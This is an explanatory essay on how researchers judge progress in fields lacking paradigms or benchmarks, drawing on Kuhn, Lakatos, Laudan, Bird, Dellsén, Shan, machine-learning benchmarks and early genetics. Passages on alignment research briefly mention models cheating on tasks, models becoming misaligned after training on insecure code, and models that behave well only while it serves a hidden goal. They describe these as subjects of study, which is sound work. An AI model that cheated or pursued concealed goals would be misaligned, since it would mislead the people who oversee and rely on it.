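# How researchers judge progress on problems without agreed paradigms or benchmarks

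## What are a paradigm and a benchmark, and what is missing without them?

A paradigm is the stock of theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Its members learn from it which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. A benchmark is a fixed public task with a score, which researchers use to compare methods. Most scientists and engineers have at least one. A chemist seldom has to argue that measuring a reaction rate is worthwhile chemistry, and someone who writes image-recognition software can look up how it ranks against other programs. Some fields have neither, including parts of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. People in these fields still have to choose problems, review papers and award funding.

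### Kuhn's paradigm

The modern use of "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls a year that he spent mostly among social scientists, whose open disagreements about legitimate problems and methods struck him. He doubted that physicists or biologists had firmer answers to such questions, though they argued about them less. He attributed this difference to the paradigms that natural scientists share, which are past achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that for a time supply model problems and solutions.

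According to *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, an achievement that plays this role must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and unfinished enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Opticks* is one of Kuhn's examples. He used the term "normal science" for the work that follows, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted paradigm.

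Kuhn compared normal science to puzzle-solving, and by a puzzle he meant a problem that can test a solver's skill. His chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* describes a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes, which can't test skill because it may have no solution. The same may be true of a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, however much people want them. A paradigm gives scientists, among other things, a way to pick problems that they can assume are solvable.

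Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in many ways (one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two), but his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* separates two main senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a community shares, including its beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that others copy when they tackle new ones. In mechanics, for example, Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see a swinging pendulum as the same situation. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a solid pendulum by treating it as many tiny Galilean pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water spurts from a hole in a tank by finding a way to treat the jet like Huygens's pendulum. A single law covers all three problems,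 but Kuhn thought that stating it in words would have been nearly useless to someone who had never seen the worked cases.

An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and it is also the standard for judging proposed solutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Scientists apply that standard by noticing a solution's resemblance to the exemplar, and Kuhn denied that rules could replace this skill.

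### Electricity before Franklin

In a pre-paradigmatic field, rival schools disagree about basic concepts, methods and standards of success. Kuhn's fullest example is electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century. One school treated attraction and the generation of charge by rubbing as the basic phenomena, dismissed repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but had as much trouble as the first with conduction. A third started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but struggled to explain attraction and repulsion.

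These electricians ran experiments, and most of them read one another's work, but they did not agree on which results mattered. Almost no early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it. People left this out because it looked mechanical, and electricians only later recognised it as electrical repulsion. Without a theory to sort the facts, all of them look about equally relevant, and collecting them becomes nearly random. Optics before Newton had a related problem, because each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about light.

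Benjamin Franklin's theory, which grew out of the fluid school, ended most of the arguments over fundamentals. It never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it handled nearly all the other effects about equally well and gave electricians a sense of which experiments were worth doing. They could then build special equipment to study a few phenomena in detail.

Kuhn's division of a field's history into periods before and after a paradigm is a simplification. In his preface he called it "much too schematic", since each early school follows something much like a paradigm of its own. By 1969 he had decided that a field has paradigms before it matures, and that maturing changes the kind of paradigm it has. A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, offers clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough person will succeed. This makes the label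 "pre-paradigmatic" harder to apply to a current field, because a school can have confident methods and its own model solutions before or after the field matures. Some people object to applying the label to alignment at all. Kuhn thought that the study of heredity had matured only recently, and he left open which parts of social science had done so at all.

### What a benchmark does

Artificial intelligence researchers also spent years making large promises with no agreed way to check them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a good part of an artificial visual system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military research agency that funded much of the field, eventually had to work out whether anyone had made progress on such problems, and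 in the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework. Researchers were given a concrete problem and public data for developing their methods, which were then scored on data that had not been used to develop them.

A benchmark of the modern kind has four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with one portion for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early one, a program looks at small grey images of handwritten digits and has to identify each as a number from 0 to 9. The score is only an average. For a model $f$, an evaluation set $D$ of inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a rule $\ell$ that measures how wrong an answer is, the error is

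$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of answers the model gets wrong. It is a fair estimate of how the model would do on new examples if the evaluation set is large, its examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, and nobody used the evaluation set to build the model.

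One use of a benchmark is to define the task. The goal "teach a computer to see" leaves open what counts as seeing. The ImageNet Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, replaced it with a task whose results anyone could check. For each photograph, a model gave five guesses from a list of 1,000 classes and was counted correct if the right label was among them.

Results also become comparable because everyone uses the same data. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) describes how a fixed dataset and a fixed prediction target remove a large source of variation between research groups. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order.

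Newcomers can start work on a public benchmark without asking permission. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, although according to statistical theory they should lock it away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. Hardt and Benjamin Recht write in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that benchmarks supplied research communities with data and also helped to organise them.

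Benchmarks also make disputes easier to settle. In the early 2010s many researchers had a low opinion of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2012 a deep network, AlexNet, beat its competitors in the ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points, and reported error rates in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), credits such results with overcoming a stigma and thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without them. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* describes the alternative to benchmarks as "rhetorical argument and incomparable anecdotes".

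A benchmark score is a measurable proxy for what researchers care about, and many machine-learning researchers think their field relies on it too much. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas above leaderboard gains, and notes that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported improvement.

A benchmark also specifies less than a paradigm. It sets a problem and a standard of success but leaves the method open, whereas an exemplar would also suggest a method. Hardt observes that benchmarks themselves followed no scientific principles, and machine learning advanced on them for years with little agreed theory of why its best methods worked. Franklin's successors had a shared theory and shared model experiments, but no leaderboard. Either a paradigm or a benchmark seems to be enough to get people working on the same thing. Progress is hard to judge in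 a field that has neither and cannot run decisive experiments.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, to work out which kinds AI systems could safely take over. In "number go up" domains, evaluators mainly check whether a clearly defined quantity improved. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment work. For example, a developer can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks and try to reduce it.

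In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was a good one, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and whether the mathematics is right. Carlsmith uses Kuhn's phrase more loosely, for any field where researchers can judge work mostly by experiment or proof. The quarrelling electricians of 1740 would probably qualify under his definition, though not under Kuhn's. Much alignment research also qualifies under Carlsmith's definition. He gives the example of Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models further on insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned.

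That leaves conceptual research, which people must judge mainly by argument because experiments and formal proofs can do little to evaluate it. They think about the question, argue, and reach a view, but no later result shows them whether they were right. Philosophy is Carlsmith's central example, along with futurism and some political debate.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it required. He does not count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a major conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its predictions and mathematics. The definition also depends on when an answer becomes available. A forecast about 2040 has a true answer, but it will come too late for anyone who must judge the forecast now. Work can also stop being conceptual research when it becomes testable. As AI systems have grown more capable,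 researchers have become able to test some ideas about deceptive models that used to be purely theoretical.

*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) had earlier divided the field by content and method. Conceptual work clarifies confused questions and looks for solutions to the problems this uncovers, while applied work tests those ideas by experiment or adapts existing parts of machine learning. A new idea about deception that somebody could test next month is conceptual under this division but not under Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's division is more useful for questions about judging progress because it picks out exactly the work that is hard to judge. But adamShimi also observes that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual work. If so, the researchers doing it lacked much of the usual peer review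 as well as experiments.

Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research includes work on three questions. The first is what distinguishes an agent, a system that pursues goals, from a mechanism that only appears to pursue them. The second is how overseers could train a model to report honestly what it knows when they cannot check it. The third is whether training that rewards good behaviour could produce a system with some other goal of its own, which behaves well only while that serves the goal. Some of this work contains mathematics. Any competent mathematician can check a theorem about agents, but people can still argue about whether its definition of "agent" captures what alignment researchers are worried about. The questions are also not obviously puzzles in Kuhn's sense, because no shared achievement assures researchers that an answer of the form they expect exists. People work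 on them because of what may depend on the answers, much as they work on a cure for cancer.

### Truth, progress and promise

Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of evaluating conceptual research is pretty weak, citing widespread and stubborn disagreements. He also notes that philosophers often agree about which work is of top quality while disagreeing about the answers. So people can judge a piece of research without judging whether its conclusion is true. At least two other judgements tend to get mixed up with the question of truth: whether past work was progress, and whether a line of work deserves more effort.

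The electricians who believed electricity was a fluid made progress with a theory that was not true as they meant it. Even at the time, *The Route to Normal Science* says, the theory could scarcely explain the known facts of attraction and repulsion. But if electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it, and trying to do so led at least two investigators independently, in the mid-1740s, to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Franklin's explanation of the jar then became the most effective argument for his theory.

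In 1740, before the Leyden jar was invented, people deciding whether the idea of electricity as a fluid deserved more effort could not appeal to its success. They could have argued that the idea, true or false, suggested something definite to try. Philosophers of science use the term "pursuit-worthiness" for how much an idea deserves further work now, as distinct from how likely it is to be true.

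A field can even leave a question of truth open with little effect on its progress. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, where Franklin had proposed one. Electricians stayed divided for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and both camps kept getting results. Kuhn himself held that later science is better because it solves more puzzles, and denied that this brings it any nearer to the truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He also named five values, including accuracy and fruitfulness, that scientists use to choose between theories.

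Past progress on a problem is also a poor guide to whether it deserves more effort. Accuracy on MNIST has reached about 99.87%, which is real progress, but hardly anyone would now advise a student to spend a career on the remaining errors.

When a field has a working benchmark, researchers can make all three judgements from more or less the same table of scores. One method beats another on the task if its score is reliably higher, the field is making progress if the error rate falls over several years, and a method deserves more effort if it keeps improving and still has room to improve. In conceptual research, each judgement needs its own argument. A reviewer who finds a paper's conclusion unconvincing would need further arguments to show that nobody learned anything from the paper or that its author should stop pursuing that line of work.

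## By what criteria can past work be called progress?

Philosophers of science have mostly developed their accounts of progress by studying sciences that clearly progressed. They often use models of the atom as an example. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, J. J. Thomson's model included electrons, Ernest Rutherford's added a nucleus, Niels Bohr's put the electrons in fixed orbits, and Erwin Schrödinger's described their positions in terms of probability. In *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén points out that every model before Schrödinger's is strictly speaking false, and that Schrödinger's may be too. Each model still improved on the one before it, so progress can't simply mean discovering the truth.

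A step can also be an improvement without anyone being able to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (Niiniluoto, 2002) separates real progress from estimated progress, which is how a step looks on the available evidence. Historians can wait for better evidence, but the electricians of the 1740s could not, and neither can people who now work on conceptual questions about AI alignment. It therefore matters whether participants could have used each criterion at the time.

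### Shared values, different choices

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five features of a good theory:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations in its domain.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach far beyond the facts it was built to explain.
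- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or new relations among known ones.

Kuhn thought these values standard and vital, but he argued that people who share them still disagree because each value is vague and the values often conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy shows both problems. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system until Johannes Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which needed a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Computing a planet's position took about as much labour in either, but to explain the rough pattern of planetary motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed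 two. Kepler and Galileo cared about the circles, but an astronomer could reasonably have cared about the labour instead.

Even a single value, such as accuracy, can favor either of two competing theories. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

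Combining the values is hard even when everyone agrees how the theories rank on each one. Suppose three theories rank P, Q, R on accuracy, Q, R, P on simplicity, and R, P, Q on scope. Then P beats Q on two values out of three, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so majority rule gives no winner. *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* (Marcoci and Nguyen, 2019) discusses a more general argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to theory choice. The theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule for merging separate rankings into one can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. Scoring the theories on a common scale would avoid the problem, but scientists have not agreed how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity.

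No rule dictates the choice, so Kuhn advised trusting the collective judgement of the trained community. Critics called this mob psychology. Kuhn replied that they had misunderstood him, because the values are good reasons for a choice even when they don't force one. His advice suits chemists better than the electricians of 1740, who had no single community to trust. Accuracy could not have settled the electricians' dispute either, because the fluid school explained conduction well and its rivals explained attraction well. The electricians could have applied four of the values at the time, guessed at fruitfulness, and still disagreed.

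### Predictions made in advance

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a stricter test. He applied it to research programmes, which are series of theories built around a core that supporters do not give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. According to Yafeng Shan's *The Functional Approach* (2022), Lakatos distinguished theoretical from empirical progress. A programme makes theoretical progress when it yields novel predictions, and empirical progress when observation or experiment confirms some of them. It is progressive as long as it keeps doing both. In a degenerating programme, supporters keep adjusting the theory to fit facts that other people have found.

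In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict that a comet would return around 1758. Astronomers could recognise the theoretical progress as soon as Halley published, but the empirical progress came only when the comet returned, half a century later. The criterion does not specify how long to wait, and a programme that has stagnated for ten years may still recover.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a prediction novel. Lakatos emphasised facts that nobody knew yet. Jarrett Leplin proposed that a prediction is novel if nobody used the fact in building the theory. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, which won over many electricians, fails Lakatos's test because the jar already existed. Whether it passes Leplin's depends on how far Franklin had the jar in mind when he built his theory, which historians may struggle to find out.

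According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Vickers has argued that successful novel predictions have historically been unreliable evidence. He would instead look for agreement among at least 95% of the relevant scientists. This criterion can't help a field whose members disagree about fundamentals.

Conceptual research does badly on Lakatos's test almost by definition, though there are exceptions. A theorist who predicted some kind of deceptive behaviour in AI models before anyone could test for it made theoretical progress in Lakatos's sense, and the prediction would also count as empirical progress if a later experiment found the behaviour. But an argument about what "agent" should mean may never yield such a prediction, and Lakatos's criterion is then little help in judging whether the argument was useful.

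### Counting solved problems

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, proposed a criterion that gives conceptual work more credit. His empirical problems are things about the natural world that need explaining, such as why heavy objects fall. His conceptual problems concern theories themselves, for example a contradiction within a theory, a clash with another accepted theory, or the question of what absolute space is. An anomaly is an empirical problem that a theory fails to solve but a rival solves. Laudan's measure of a theory $T$ can be written

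$$E(T) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i - \sum_{j \in A} w_j - \sum_{k \in C} w_k$$

where $S$ is the set of empirical problems that $T$ solves, $A$ its anomalies, $C$ the conceptual problems it generates, and each $w$ the importance of a problem. A field progresses when its theories score higher than the ones before.

In *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*, Shan compares a theory that has solved 50 significant problems and has 10 outstanding with one that has solved 10 and has 50 outstanding. If every problem counts equally, subtracting outstanding problems from solved ones gives scores of 40 and −40. If each solved problem instead adds $s$ points and each outstanding one subtracts $u$, the first theory leads by $40s + 40u$, which is positive for any positive $s$ and $u$. The second theory could score higher only if some of its individual problems were far more important than the rest.

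Closer scores are much less stable. Suppose theories A and B solve the same 18 problems. A also solves 12 that B cannot, and B solves 6 that A cannot. A has solved 30 problems and faces 6 anomalies, while B has solved 24 and faces 12. A generates 14 conceptual problems and B generates 4.

| How the problems count | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| All count 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Conceptual problems count 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
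| Anomalies count 2 | 4 | −4 |
| The 6 problems that only B solves count 2, both for B and against A | 4 | 14 |

A wins in the first and third rows and B in the others, although neither theory changed. Shan objects that Laudan gives no way to set these weights. It is unclear how to put a number on a problem's importance, or how to compare an anomaly with a conceptual problem.

It is unclear what counts as one problem. Working out the orbit of Mars could count as one problem or as infinitely many, because Newton's mechanics also answers a separate question for each later moment, namely where Mars will be then, given a starting position.

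Laudan holds that the weights are set within a research tradition, his rough counterpart to Kuhn's paradigm. A field without a paradigm has several traditions and so several sets of weights. The attraction school of electricians, for example, could have said that conduction mattered little. Laudan's treatment of anomalies partly solves this, because conduction counts against that school once the fluid school can explain it, but the attraction school would still decide how much it counts.

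Dellsén notes that, on Laudan's account, a tradition also makes progress when it decides that an unsolved problem was never a real one. Sometimes this should count as progress, because in conceptual research, showing that a question rests on a confusion may be the most useful thing anyone does with it. But a school that is stuck has a motive to declare its hardest questions confused, and Laudan's way of counting problems can't distinguish that from showing that a question really is confused.

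### Answers derived from a false theory

In 2007 the philosopher Alexander Bird objected to Kuhn and Laudan with a thought experiment, which Shan retells. A community accepts a false theory and spends years deriving solutions from it. Every solution is false, but the number of solved problems rises and the field appears to be progressing. When a true theory replaces the false one, the number falls because the new theory has solved fewer problems so far, and the change looks like a step backwards. Bird's historical example is Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had found a theory to explain this, he would have solved a problem that does not exist.

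Laudan left truth out of his criterion because he wanted one that scientists could apply, and he thought truth was "closed to epistemic access", since so many theories once taken to be true had turned out false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niiniluoto suggests a partial repair. Real progress could depend on how many problems a theory can solve, with the number solved so far only an estimate. A new theory that is true could then be ahead of its rival before anyone had done the work to show it.

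Bird's case is persuasive because the reader knows which theory is false. Researchers working within that theory don't know this, so telling them to count only true solutions would not help them. The case does describe a real danger for a field in which the same small group sets the problems and judges the answers. An experiment might show such a group that it is wrong, but in conceptual research that may take an outsider with a good counterargument.

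### Truth, knowledge and understanding

Three other accounts avoid Bird's objection by requiring some kind of contact with the facts.

On the truth-approximation account, which Karl Popper began and Niiniluoto developed, a field progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. Niiniluoto starts with a list of complete answers to a question, $h_1, \dots, h_n$, exactly one of which, $h^*$, is true. A function $Tr(g, h^*)$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for how close a theory $g$ comes to $h^*$. Replacing $g$ with $g'$ is real progress if $Tr(g, h^*) < Tr(g', h^*)$. Nobody can compute this without already knowing $h^*$, so researchers have to use the expected value on their evidence $e$:

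$$V(g) = P(h_1 \mid e)\,Tr(g, h_1) + \dots + P(h_n \mid e)\,Tr(g, h_n)$$

The step looks like progress if this number rises. A new truth can therefore make a theory worse. Suppose someone believes that the solar system has 9 or 20 planets, and then learns, correctly, that it has 8 or 20. Together these imply 20, which is further from the right answer, 8, than the original belief was.

Niiniluoto's formula needs a list of possible answers, a measure of the distance between them, and a probability for each. A field with rival schools is unlikely to agree on any of these. David Miller also objects that the same change may count as progress when people state the theories in one vocabulary but as a step back when they use another, and rival schools often use different vocabularies.

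Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, identifies progress with the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Knowledge requires justification as well as true belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Bird illustrates this with René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced the discovery of "N-rays" based on very unreliable observations. N-rays do not exist, but Bird argues that even if they did, Blondlot would have made no progress, because he had no good grounds for believing in them.

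Darrell Rowbottom disagrees, arguing in *What scientific progress is not* (2010) that unjustified beliefs can count as progress and that false ones can promote it. Bird also has to explain how a series of false theories, like the early models of the atom, could add to knowledge. He answers that each false theory implies weaker claims that are true, for example that the theory is approximately right. But scientists usually state their theories exactly, and seldom know at the time how much margin of error their theories would need to be true.

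On Bird's account, a divided field can make progress by gaining knowledge, even while its main question stays open. People who disagree about what an agent is can all come to know that a theorem follows from its assumptions, or that a particular definition fails in a particular case. Such progress may be trivial, because the account has no criterion for which knowledge is worth having. Dellsén's example of worthless knowledge is that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city.

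In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén defines progress in terms of understanding instead. For him, understanding something means grasping a reasonably accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. For example, Huygens's formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, $T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, shows how that time depends on the pendulum's length $L$ and the strength of gravity $g$. The pendulum's mass isn't in the formula because it makes no difference. Science progresses when it makes public the information that enables people to improve such models. Results that a company keeps secret therefore don't count, and neither does the correlation between storks and births, because it doesn't improve anyone's model of what either depends on.

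For Dellsén, an explanation can count as progress without being justified. He counts Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, as progress even though it relied on a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. He also distinguishes work that constitutes progress from work that only promotes it by making later progress more likely. Collecting data usually only promotes progress. Much conceptual work could likewise be defended as preparation for someone else's experiment, but researchers can't know whether it really was preparation unless someone runs that experiment.

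Franklin's work can count as progress on all three accounts. He got closer to the truth than the schools that ignored conduction, and his followers knew more about how charge moves and how a Leyden jar stores it. They also understood better which effects depended on which. But this judgment relies on later physics, which shows what Franklin got right and wrong. While a question is still open, researchers have no later theory to rely on and have to estimate progress from the evidence and arguments they have.

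### Useful problems

Shan begins his own account by objecting that Kuhn and Laudan said little about where problems come from. He considers finding a good problem as much of an achievement as solving one. It means proposing a question, refining it, and making it specific enough to work on. A solution usually includes a vocabulary, practical instructions, hypotheses, and patterns of reasoning for using the rest, not just a true statement.

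According to Shan, science progresses if people propose more useful research problems together with their solutions. By "more useful" he means better problems, not a larger number of them. A problem and its solution are useful if they meet two conditions:

- Other people can repeat this way of defining and solving the problem.
- It gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and for generating more testable ones, across more areas or disciplines.

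In 2022 Shan restated the account in terms of "exemplary practices", which are particular ways of defining and solving problems that others can take up, close to Kuhn's exemplars. His main case is Mendel's pea experiments. Early geneticists who worded Mendel's laws differently still shared Mendel's way of working. Looking at shared practices helps in judging a young field, because its members may agree on how to attack a problem well before they agree on a theory.

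Shan says his account avoids Laudan's difficulty with weights because it requires no counting. This seems only partly right. If one approach is easier to repeat and another opens up more areas, somebody still has to decide which is more useful, which raises Kuhn's problem of conflicting values again. Shan also accepts that usefulness varies between communities.

Dellsén suspects that Shan's account is both too narrow and too broad. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, physicists applied Newton's mechanics to one phenomenon after another. Dellsén thinks each application was progress, although none introduced a new practice. Medieval bloodletting, however, was a repeatable practice with plenty of problems and solutions, and the account may count it as progress because Shan does not require the underlying theory to be true. Shan could reply that bloodletting offered no *reliable* framework,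 but would then have to explain "reliable", and the natural explanation is that the treatment has to work.

Bird objects that small additions to knowledge also count as progress. Shan (2022), in *Philosophical Analyses of Scientific Progress*, summarises the objection fairly: people can make progress just by learning that a new phenomenon such as X-rays exists, before they have any new understanding or method. Bird also gives the example of cataloguing stars. Shan answers a related complaint, that not all progress involves solving a problem, by saying that he treats defining and solving problems as intertwined and does not make solving central. This doesn't explain why learning that X-rays exist counts as progress. His original wording was safer because it said that science progresses *if* people propose more useful problems and solutions, which allows for other kinds of progress. The 2022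 version says "if and only if". The account survives Bird's objection if it is taken to describe one important kind of progress.

Under this account, conceptual research makes the most progress when it turns a vague worry into a testable question. A way of posing questions that other researchers adopt and use on new cases can also count as progress. A correct argument that settles one question but leads to no further work counts for much less, and here Bird's account seems the better guide.

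Within a year or two, participants may be able to check some of Shan's conditions, such as whether people outside the original group can repeat an approach and whether it has raised questions its inventor had not thought of. But an approach can take decades to spread to other disciplines, and a community can overlook a useful one, as students of heredity did with Mendel's work until 1900. Anyone who has to decide sooner is judging the approach's pursuit-worthiness, and past progress is only one kind of evidence for that.

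## How did early genetics settle on a productive approach?

In 1900, researchers studying heredity had no common theory and disagreed about whether to make controlled crosses or measure whole populations. Without waiting for anyone to settle this dispute, a laboratory in New York had by 1918 developed a way to study heredity in fruit flies that its students could learn, extend and check by counting.

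### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in what is now the Czech Republic, published his pea experiments in 1866. Earlier breeders had crossed many plants, but Mendel complained that nobody had counted the different forms among the offspring in each generation, which made it impossible to look for a numerical law. *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel* (Abbott and Fairbanks, 2016) translates his account of an eight-year attempt to count these forms and find such a law.

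Mendel obtained 34 varieties of pea, grew them for two years to see whether they bred true, and kept 22. He then chose seven characters that each had two clearly distinct forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds. He left out characters that differed only by "more or less", because he could not sort those plants reliably.

When Mendel crossed round-seeded pea plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the hybrid seeds were round. He grew 253 plants from these seeds, let them fertilise themselves, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The wrinkled form had disappeared for a generation and come back unchanged, so he called it recessive and the round form dominant. Individual plants varied widely (one bore 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled, another 14 and 15), but the totals for the other six traits were also close to 3 to 1.

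He then grew 565 plants from the round seeds. Only 193 of them produced nothing but round seeds, while 372 produced both kinds, just as the hybrids had. So about a third of the round seeds bred true and two thirds did not. In modern terms, each plant carries two copies of a factor, $A$ for round or $a$ for wrinkled, and passes on one of them at random. Two hybrids, each $Aa$, then have offspring in the proportions

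$$\tfrac14\,AA + \tfrac12\,Aa + \tfrac14\,aa$$

and because $AA$ and $Aa$ look alike, three seeds in four are round.

Mendel also tested this explanation on crosses he had not used to find it. If a plant hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour makes four kinds of germ cell in equal numbers, crossing it with a plant that has wrinkled green seeds should produce four kinds of seed in equal numbers. In one such experiment he counted 31 round yellow, 26 round green, 27 wrinkled yellow and 26 wrinkled green seeds. By Lakatos's standard, this was theoretical and empirical progress within a few growing seasons.

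Some of Mendel's results may fit his expectations too well. The statistician Ronald Fisher later concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of the experiments to make them fit. The review *Mendel* reports that leading pea geneticists still disagree about this. The 3:1 ratio holds either way, since others have found it in many organisms.

Hardly anyone took up Mendel's results for 34 years, perhaps partly because readers wanted to know where species come from. They could easily have taken his ratios for a curiosity about peas. According to *Mendel and Darwin*, the role of hybrids in the evolution of new species was among the most heavily researched topics of Mendel's lifetime, and Mendel presented his work as a search for the law by which hybrids develop. Mendel himself wrote that a final verdict would need detailed experiments on many plant families.

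In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reached similar results and found Mendel's paper at almost the same time. Unlike readers in 1866, they had done crossing experiments of their own, which the paper helped them explain.

### The law of ancestral heredity

A rival approach already existed. Francis Galton, a half-cousin of Charles Darwin, had studied heredity by measuring people and comparing relatives. The mathematician Karl Pearson and the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon developed his methods into biometry, the statistical study of living things. As Walton, Aylward and colleagues explain in *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy* (2025), Galton's law of ancestral heredity assigned half of a person's heritage to the parents, a quarter to the grandparents, an eighth to the great-grandparents, and so on. For a character such as height,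 the law can be written

$$D_0 = \tfrac12 D_1 + \tfrac14 D_2 + \tfrac18 D_3 + \cdots$$

where $D_0$ is how far one should expect the child to be above or below the population's average, $D_1$ is the average deviation of the two parents, $D_2$ that of the four grandparents, and so on back. If the parents average 8 cm above the mean, the grandparents 4 cm, and all earlier generations were average, the child should be about 5 cm above it.

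Galton also had a way to estimate children's heights from their parents' heights alone. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* gives the example of parents who average 9 cm above the mean. Their children should average two thirds of that, or 6 cm above the mean. The fraction is larger than the law's one half because tall parents tend to have tall ancestors, and the estimate includes those ancestors' influence.

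The biometricians judged an approach by how accurately it predicted the average offspring of a given ancestry, and they could apply theirs to almost anything measurable. Pearson stopped at prediction because he held that "all science is description and not explanation", and he wrote in 1898 that Galton's law, if roughly correct, covered the whole theory of heredity. Mendel's followers wanted to know what happened in the germ cells. Both groups used numbers, but for different purposes, so a success by one group's standard did not necessarily impress the other.

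### Weldon's peas

In 1901 Weldon bought peas from commercial seed suppliers to help him understand Mendel's paper. His review of it, published the next year in the biometricians' journal *Biometrika*, included two photographic plates. One showed peas arranged by how wrinkled they were, and the other showed peas ranging from deep green to deep yellow, with many shades in between. The historian Gregory Radick discusses these plates in *Alternative Paths for Genetics, Then and Now* (2024) and stresses that Weldon did not deny that people sometimes find Mendel's patterns. Weldon objected that Mendel had produced such clean patterns by choosing particular varieties and purifying them, and that other choices would have shown other patterns at least as instructive.

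Mendel's paper supports part of this. He warned that counting yellow and green seeds took care because some green seeds were paler than others and easy to miss. He thought this fading had nothing to do with being a hybrid and reported that plants did not pass it on. Weldon thought a student of heredity should be curious about all the causes of such variation, including those Mendel had set aside in order to count.

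Weldon described peas more accurately than Mendel did. But he had not shown that Mendel's categories misled anyone who worked only with Mendel's purified varieties, which gave the same ratios year after year. It was still unclear how far those varieties represented heredity in general. Mendel had only assumed that less clear-cut characters follow the same rules.

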